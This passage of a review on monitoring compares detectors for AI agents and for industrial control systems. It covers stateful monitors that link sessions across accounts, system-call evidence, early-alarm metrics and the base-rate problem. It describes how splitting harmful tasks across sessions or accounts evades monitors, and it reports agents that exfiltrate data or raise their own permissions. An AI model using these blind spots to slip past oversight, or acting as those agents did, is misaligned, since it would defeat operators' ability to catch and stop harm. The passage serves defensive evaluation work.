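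False progress was much harder to detect. With GPT-4o filling in the forms, RGE flagged 30 of 31 runs with false progress on desktop tasks, but only 1 of 26 on financial tasks and 1 of 30 on clinical ones. On a desktop, the monitor can detect, for example, that the volume is already at maximum. An analyst who rereads a company report may be checking the answer or wasting time, and the record looks the same either way. He et al. argue that changing the threshold can't fix this, because the monitor has no evidence of when the task was finished. The water-tank monitors had the same problem when they lacked a sensor for the quantity that mattered.

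### Suspicious requests from one user

A harmful task may also be spread over many conversations. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used AI for each stage of the application. A request for help with a cover letter contains nothing for a monitor to flag.

One benchmark compares monitors that judge each request separately with those that judge a user's history. The requests were fragments of larger biology and cybersecurity questions. A fragment counted as harmful if it came from a question that well-protected models refuse, and as harmless if it came from one they answer. Llama Guard, a small model built to flag unsafe text, had an AUC of only 0.60 on single fragments, which rose to 0.76 after training on examples of this kind.

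For the stateful version, Brown and colleagues stored each user's most suspicious requests (up to 30, from a history of 10 to 400) and had a language model judge them together. They had first tried keeping only the latest requests, but that method loses an early warning sign once enough ordinary requests follow it. Ranking by suspicion keeps the warning sign however old it is.

| Model that makes the judgement | AUC, single requests | AUC, stored requests |
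|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, after training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model did worse at first but gained far more from the history. Brown and colleagues attribute this gain to its better ability to learn from context, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

The trained Llama Guard was also used to select which requests to store. It had been trained on examples of the same kind of misuse, so an operator facing a new kind should expect worse results. Even in this favourable setting, false positives rose a lot when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's history.

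The method assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account. If the requests come from several accounts, each account's history contains only some of the evidence.

### Related sessions across accounts

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had uncovered an AI-assisted espionage campaign by connecting evidence from separate agent sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that makes such connections automatically while the agents are still working (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). It groups sessions by topic, so it doesn't need to know who owns which account.

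The monitor first uses a language model to score each request, along with the session so far, from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. A standard monitor would simply refuse any request that scored above a threshold.

The monitor then compares the session with earlier ones. A separate model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The monitor compares this list only with the centre of each existing group of sessions, so it doesn't have to search every past session. It adds the session to the nearest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. It keeps the most suspicious sessions in each group and discards duplicates.

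The monitor triggers a review if the latest request looks suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if the sum of the group's highest scores is high enough. Suppose four sessions from different accounts score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the threshold for the sum is 2. None of these scores would justify a refusal, but their total of 2.1 triggers a review. A language model then reads the sessions together and decides whether to allow the latest request.

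Like a CUSUM, this lets weak signals add up. But the signals don't have to be consecutive, and a run of harmless sessions doesn't reduce the total.

The researchers tested the monitor on 50 cybersecurity exercises, which they treated as harmful, and split the work on each among separate agent sessions. They mixed these sessions with recordings of harmless work, mostly by coding and web-browsing agents, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. A harmful task counted as caught if the monitor refused any part of it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

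| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

In the last two rows, both monitors catch the same share of harmful tasks, but the standard one interrupts about twice as many harmless conversations. At those rates, the 27,200 harmless conversations in one of the test streams would lead to roughly 2,450 interruptions instead of 1,170.

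The drop in the stateful monitor's recall from over 80 to 65.8 percent probably reflects stricter settings on both monitors as well as the extra traffic. The false-positive rate was lower, and the standard monitor's recall also fell, from 75 to 55 percent, although it judges each session alone and shouldn't be affected by the others. Brown and colleagues write that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but these figures don't clearly show that.

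The stateful monitor was also faster, with a detection time of 25.4 harmful steps when there were a hundred harmless conversations per harmful one, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor with a recall of 68.3 percent. These figures seem to describe the slowest detections, not typical ones. Missed tasks count at their full length, so part of the improvement reflects the stateful monitor's higher recall (85 percent). Still, 25 harmful steps could do a lot of damage.

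For about 99 percent of requests, the stateful monitor took little longer than the standard one. The remaining one percent or so were noticeably slower, mainly because of the review. This makes the approach practical for a company with many users, unlike reading every session alongside all related ones.

Some of the gain may come from the stateful monitor checking borderline requests twice, while the standard monitor checks them once. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of memory. The standard monitor's baseline catch rate is also uncertain. In an earlier test in the same paper, it caught only about a fifth of the divided tasks at modest false-positive rates, compared with 55 to 75 percent in the main comparison.

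The test may also overstate how well both monitors work, because much of the harmless traffic was ordinary software work, which is fairly easy to distinguish from a security exercise. Companies pay people to do very similar exercises on their own systems, and the researchers acknowledge in their instructions to the reviewing model that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months looking for weaknesses. They found that related sessions could end up in neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous sessions could stay in a group for too long and cause false alarms. In response, the team let the monitor draw on several related groups at once, ranked the stored evidence and removed duplicates.

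In the tests, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose over the first few thousand words and then levelled off. Activity from other sessions helped even with attacks that nobody had divided up, because the testers tended to try similar things again in new sessions.

Brown and colleagues write that stateful monitoring "does not solve distributed misuse". It works when the separate pieces leave enough related evidence for the monitor to group them, and the researchers expect a determined attacker could still hide some of that evidence.

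### Evidence from the operating system

So far the monitors have relied on what the agent writes and which tools it calls. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, added a record of what the computer did. A program must make a system call to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data, and a monitor can log these calls.

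Of the studies, this one most resembles industrial monitoring, because many of its detectors work with numbers. King and colleagues recorded 4,047 agent sessions and reduced each to 86 values, such as how many files the programs opened and how long the user's request was. System calls supplied 57 of the values, and the application (the conversation and the tools) supplied the other 29. The detectors judged each session after it had ended, so the study compares sources of evidence and doesn't test whether a monitor needs a memory.

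The team tested ten detectors, including language models that read a text version of the same evidence. When the test contained the same kinds of attack as the training data, all ten did best with both sources combined. When it contained only unfamiliar kinds, seven of the ten did best with both. On the unfamiliar attacks, XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.750 with its better single source and 0.850 with both. The highest AUC on these attacks was 0.922, from a language model that the team had trained to read system calls alone.

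Application evidence and system calls each cover gaps in the other. For one kind of data leak, the average AUC was 0.586 with application evidence and 0.976 with system calls, because the conversation didn't show the secret being read or copied. When an attack changed only the text that the agent retrieved, application evidence did better, at 0.906 compared with 0.703. Comparing several signals helped GeCo at water plants for a similar reason.

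Simple limits on the system-call counts would probably not have been enough. On the most useful counts, a typical harmful session looked the same as a typical harmless one, and differences appeared only in the highest tenth of values. King and colleagues also tried the default rules of Falco, a widely used program that watches for suspicious system calls. On unfamiliar attacks, its AUC was 0.572, only slightly better than guessing. Falco's developers wrote those rules for servers, where starting new programs and searching through files is more unusual than for an agent.

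A detector trained on one agent can also fail on another. King and colleagues recorded 592 more sessions with a different language model and different software around it. XGBoost still performed well, with an AUC of 0.842, but another detector, TabPFN, scored 0.662, down from 0.874 in the test on unfamiliar attacks. They traced the drop to a count of temporary files. The first agent created such files in every session, but the second created none in 57 percent of its sessions, so what was normal for the first was not a reliable guide to the second.

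## When can a reported detection rate be trusted?

The same monitor, tested on the same recording, can have a detection rate of 91 percent or 10 percent, depending on what the researchers count. The rate can also fall sharply when the attacks differ from those in the training data. Even a high rate may be little use if harm is rare, because false alarms then greatly outnumber true ones.

### Counting time, events or early warnings

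Suppose a recording contains ten attacks on a water tank. One lasts 91 minutes and the other nine last a minute each. Monitor A sounds its alarm throughout the long attack and misses the short ones, while monitor B does the opposite. Monitor C sounds its alarm only in the last minute of each attack.

| Monitor | Attack time flagged | Attacks flagged | Attacks flagged within five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
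| A | 91% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 10% | 100% | 90% |

Which monitor is best depends on what the attacks do. If the long attack overflows the tank after an hour and the short ones are harmless, only A prevents any damage. C has a perfect score by event, but its alarm comes half an hour after the overflow.

The SWaT recording has the same imbalance. Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, found that a single attack makes up 63 percent of the recording's total attack time. A monitor that caught only this attack would have a recall of 63 percent by time but 3 percent by event. The neural network Seq2SeqNN missed this attack and had a very low recall by time, yet it was among the best detectors on a newer measure that weights every attack equally.

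Counting events has a different weakness, because a monitor can score well just by raising alarms often. A monitor that goes off at random in 1 percent of all seconds has a 99.8 percent chance of going off at least once during a ten-minute attack, which counts as a detection. Lamberts and colleagues included a random monitor in their comparison on SWaT, and it scored higher than two published detectors, PASAD and TABOR, on one of the newer time-aware measures.

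Accuracy, the share of all readings that a monitor classifies correctly, is even easier to misread. Attacks make up 12 percent of the SWaT test data, so a monitor that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 88 percent.

### What researchers usually report

Lamberts and colleagues surveyed 609 papers, published up to 2021, that proposed attack detectors for industrial systems. The papers used 186 different measures, counting small variations as separate measures. Measures that treat each data point separately made up 89.8 percent of all uses. Only 48 papers reported how long detection took, and 16 used the newer time-aware measures. Another 157 gave no numerical measure of detection.

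Of the 265 papers that reported recall, only 57 percent also reported precision, which would expose a monitor that is always in alarm.

Most of the papers (509) tested their detector on a single dataset, so a good result may reflect the peculiarities of one plant. The survey stops at 2021, and some later work is more careful. Wolsing's 2026 tests, for example, covered four systems and counted both attacks and false alarms.

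### Early alarms on AI agents

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) measured how early monitors flag coding agents that turn to harmful actions. They marked the step at which each harmful run first went wrong. Their early intervention rate is the share of flagged harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at that step or within the next three. If an agent goes wrong at step 8, a first alarm at steps 8 to 11 counts as early and one at step 12 counts as late. An alarm at step 5 doesn't count as early, because the agent hasn't done anything wrong yet.

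The rate excludes missed runs, so a monitor that flags one harmful run early and misses all the others would get a perfect score. Felicia and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the rate by recall, which gives the share of all harmful runs that a monitor catches early. The last column of the table shows this share for their test of 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Harmful runs caught early |
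|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Pattern rules, then language model | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 847 pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 23 kinds of constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 2% |

The pattern rules had respectable recall, but they also flagged 78 percent of the harmless runs, and on harmful runs their first alarm came an average of five steps before the agent went wrong. Alarms at random steps would have had an early intervention rate of 0.24, slightly better than the rules' rate.

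Felicia and colleagues tested only one set of patterns, which is weak evidence for their conclusion that pattern-based monitors in general are unsuited to real-time oversight. The rules that Wang and colleagues wrote for a household robot did stop the dangerous step itself. Language models also generated every run in Felicia and colleagues' test, and all of the runs involved a coding agent.

A three-step delay can be too long if the first step does the damage. The monitors in this test judged each step before the agent carried it out, so an alarm at the harmful step could have prevented the harm. The language model's alarm typically came at that step. Its timing was least reliable when an agent quietly moved data or raised its own permissions, with rates of 0.78 and 0.72, though each category contained only about 18 harmful runs.

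### Attacks missing from the training data

Many detectors are trained on labelled examples of attacks. Researchers often shuffle a recording and use 80 percent of it for training and the rest for testing, so every type of attack in the test also appears in the training data. In *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), Kus, Wolsing and colleagues instead left out one type or category of attack at a time during training and measured how well detectors recognised the omitted attacks.

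Researchers tested a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on 274,628 network messages recorded from a small gas pipeline, which included 35 types of attack. For some of the attack types left out of training, recall fell to between 3.2 and 14.7 percent. In one of the most extreme cases, they left out a whole category of forged commands, and the random forest's recall on it dropped from 97.8 to 2.2 percent. Precision barely changed, so it would not have revealed the problem.

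Three types of attack used command codes that never occur in normal operation, and the random forest and the neural network detected practically all of them, even without training examples.

Three of the attacks sent false pressure readings. Two of them used obviously out-of-range values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and all three detectors caught them without having trained on them. The third mostly sent values within the normal range, such as 7.52, and recall on it dropped sharply in all three detectors. A random forest trained only on this third attack also caught many of the out-of-range attacks, but training on out-of-range values didn't help with in-range ones. A high detection rate on extreme values is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch subtler ones.

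These findings apply to detectors that learn from attacks, such as the random forest that Ghaeini and colleagues trained on the same attack it later had to detect. They don't apply directly to Wolsing's range check or to GeCo, because their training data contain no attacks to leave out. Choosing their settings or signals with hindsight can still improve their results, but Kus and colleagues didn't study this.

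Detectors for AI agents seem to handle unfamiliar attacks somewhat better: XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.850 on them in the study by King and colleagues. That figure depends on what counts as an attack. They counted a session as harmful only if the planted attack took effect. When they also counted sessions where the attack was present but had no effect, including those where nothing triggered it, the AUC of their trained detectors fell by 0.08 to 0.18.

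### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose an AI system takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90

False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. Raising recall to 100 percent would add ten true alarms, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 5,000 false ones. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 percent.

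Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2012) describe a typical case in which a system logs a million records a day and has one or two intrusions, each leaving ten records. With two intrusions, only 20 records in a million are harmful. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-positive rate of 0.002 percent for half of its alarms to be real.

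Test data usually contain a far higher share of harmful actions than this, which makes precision look better than it would be in use. The table shows how the precision of a monitor with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate changes with the share of actions that are harmful.

| Share of cases that are harmful | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | StepShield's main test | 98.9% |
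| 22% | Gas pipeline recording | 96.2% |
| 12% | SWaT test recording | 92.5% |
| 8.1% | StepShield's larger collection of runs | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 harmful actions in a million | 0.9% |

Felicia and colleagues make this correction for their own monitors. If 8.1 percent of runs are harmful, 60 percent of the language model's alarms are real, compared with 8.9 percent for the pattern rules. But at a company whose agents go wrong in one run out of a thousand, fewer than 2 percent of the language model's alarms would be real.

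Checking all 10,089 alarms at five minutes each would take an operator about 840 hours. After a few hundred false alarms in a row, most people would probably check less carefully or turn the monitor off. The workload also depends on how the false positives are grouped. For a sensor that reports once a second, the 864 false positives a day could be 864 separate alarms or a single alarm lasting about 14 minutes.

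Blocking actions automatically avoids reviewer fatigue, but the monitor would stop 111 harmless actions for every harmful one. This can still be worthwhile if, for example, each harmful payment costs $10,000 and each needless block costs $20 in staff time. The monitor then prevents $900,000 of losses at a cost of about $200,000. In a plant, though, Lamberts and colleagues warn that blocking suspicious traffic may do more harm than the suspected attack.

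### Tuning and training data

A detector may also need more data or better settings than an operator can provide. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of attack examples used to train a random forest on the gas pipeline recording. Its recall fell from 98.7 percent with about 48,000 examples to about 44 percent with 5,000. Few operators have recorded even 5,000 attack messages on their own equipment, and collecting them would mean attacking a working plant.

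Checks that learn from normal operation avoid this problem, but someone still has to choose their settings. Wolsing and colleagues tried 10,000 random combinations of settings for the range check and for TABOR, and calculated each one's F1 score on SWaT.

| Detector | Settings to choose | Typical (median) F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| TABOR | 7 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

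Comparing only the best scores would make the two detectors seem about equally good, but an operator without recorded attacks can't search for the best settings and is more likely to get close to the typical score. Bad settings can also ruin the range check's precision, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.99.

Published detection rates may come from unusually favourable settings. The developers of Invariant, a rule-mining detector, reported a recall of 0.47 on the WADI dataset, but the median recall over random settings was 0.20. Wolsing and colleagues assume the developers had optimised their settings.

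The team took the ten best combinations of settings from one plant's recording and applied them to another plant's. On average, these combinations did no better than random ones, and their F1 scores were 0.18 below the best possible.

In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026) at RWTH Aachen University describe related problems with using a single model to monitor a plant's network and its physical process. Their method needed continuous readings, such as water levels, sorted into a few categories, and the best way to sort them depended on the measure of success. Putting an equal number of readings in each category gave an accuracy of 0.77 and a precision of 0.71, but recall by time rounded to zero. The same option still scored 0.66 on a time-aware measure that gives precision much more weight than recall. Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion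 detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* points out that a plant operator who buys a detector can't know which measure the vendor tuned it for.

Lenz and colleagues also tried a language model, hoping to avoid manual settings altogether. Monitoring all of SWaT at once took more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. When they applied the model to one part of the plant at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly, except in a part whose readings varied little. They don't name the model, so this is weak evidence about language models in general.

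Harmless changes in a plant can also cause false alarms. In a simulation, Lenz and colleagues replaced a wired network link with a wireless one and measured the time between messages. The average stayed at about 46 milliseconds, but under radio interference the standard deviation rose from 0.37 to about 1.5 milliseconds. They didn't count the resulting false alarms. If the times follow a bell curve, a check that allows three of the wired link's standard deviations would flag about one message in 370 on that link, but roughly 45 percent of messages on the disturbed link, or around ten a second.

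### Seventy-five days in a paper factory

Almgren, Aoudi and colleagues (2018), in *The Nuts and Bolts of Deploying Process-Level IDS in Industrial Control Systems*, ran PASAD for 75 days in a working Swedish paper factory. They trained it on eight days of readings of the paper's water content, then set the alarm threshold slightly above the highest value it reached in 15 days of normal operation. PASAD raised no false alarms during the rest of the test, even after maintenance interrupted the data for about 18 hours.

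This is encouraging, but the team monitored only one of more than 1,300 data registers on a single machine. Two months without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of one every 20 days. At that rate, separate monitors on 1,300 registers would produce about 65 false alarms a day. The eight days of training data were also too short to cover a full cycle of the signal. The team didn't attack the factory, so the experiment gives no detection rate.

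### What a test of in-range sequences would have to report

For a test to be sound, the researchers would have to publish the limits and confirm that every step of every harmful sequence stays within them. Otherwise, a range check could catch some of the sequences and inflate the detection rate, as it would on SWaT. The researchers would also have to show that each sequence does real harm, so that flagging a merely unusual sequence doesn't count as detecting a harmful one.

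A test's harmless sequences need to be chosen as carefully as its harmful ones. If the level rises 2 millimetres a second, a normal refill from 0.5 to 0.8 metres and an overflow from 0.8 to 1.1 metres each take 150 "open" commands. If the test left out normal refills, a monitor that flags every long run of "open" commands would get a perfect score.

The results should count recall by event and report it separately for each kind of harm, because a monitor that tracks a running total may catch a slow build-up but miss actions that are harmful because of their timing. They should also state how many sequences the researchers tested. If a monitor catches nine of ten harmful sequences, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 98 percent. Showing that its false-positive rate is below 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 harmless sequences without a false alarm.

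Researchers should measure delay against the last moment when someone could still prevent the harm. For the tank with the slow-closing valve, that moment came when the level reached 1.08 metres. An alarm at 1.09 metres would count as a detection, but the tank would still overflow.

In a fair comparison, researchers would adjust stateless and stateful monitors to raise the same number of false alarms over a long period of normal operation, including start-ups and maintenance. They would have to fix all settings before seeing the test sequences, and include some kinds of sequence that had not been used for training or tuning. If an attacker might adapt to the monitor, the researchers would also need to report the largest deviation that went undetected.
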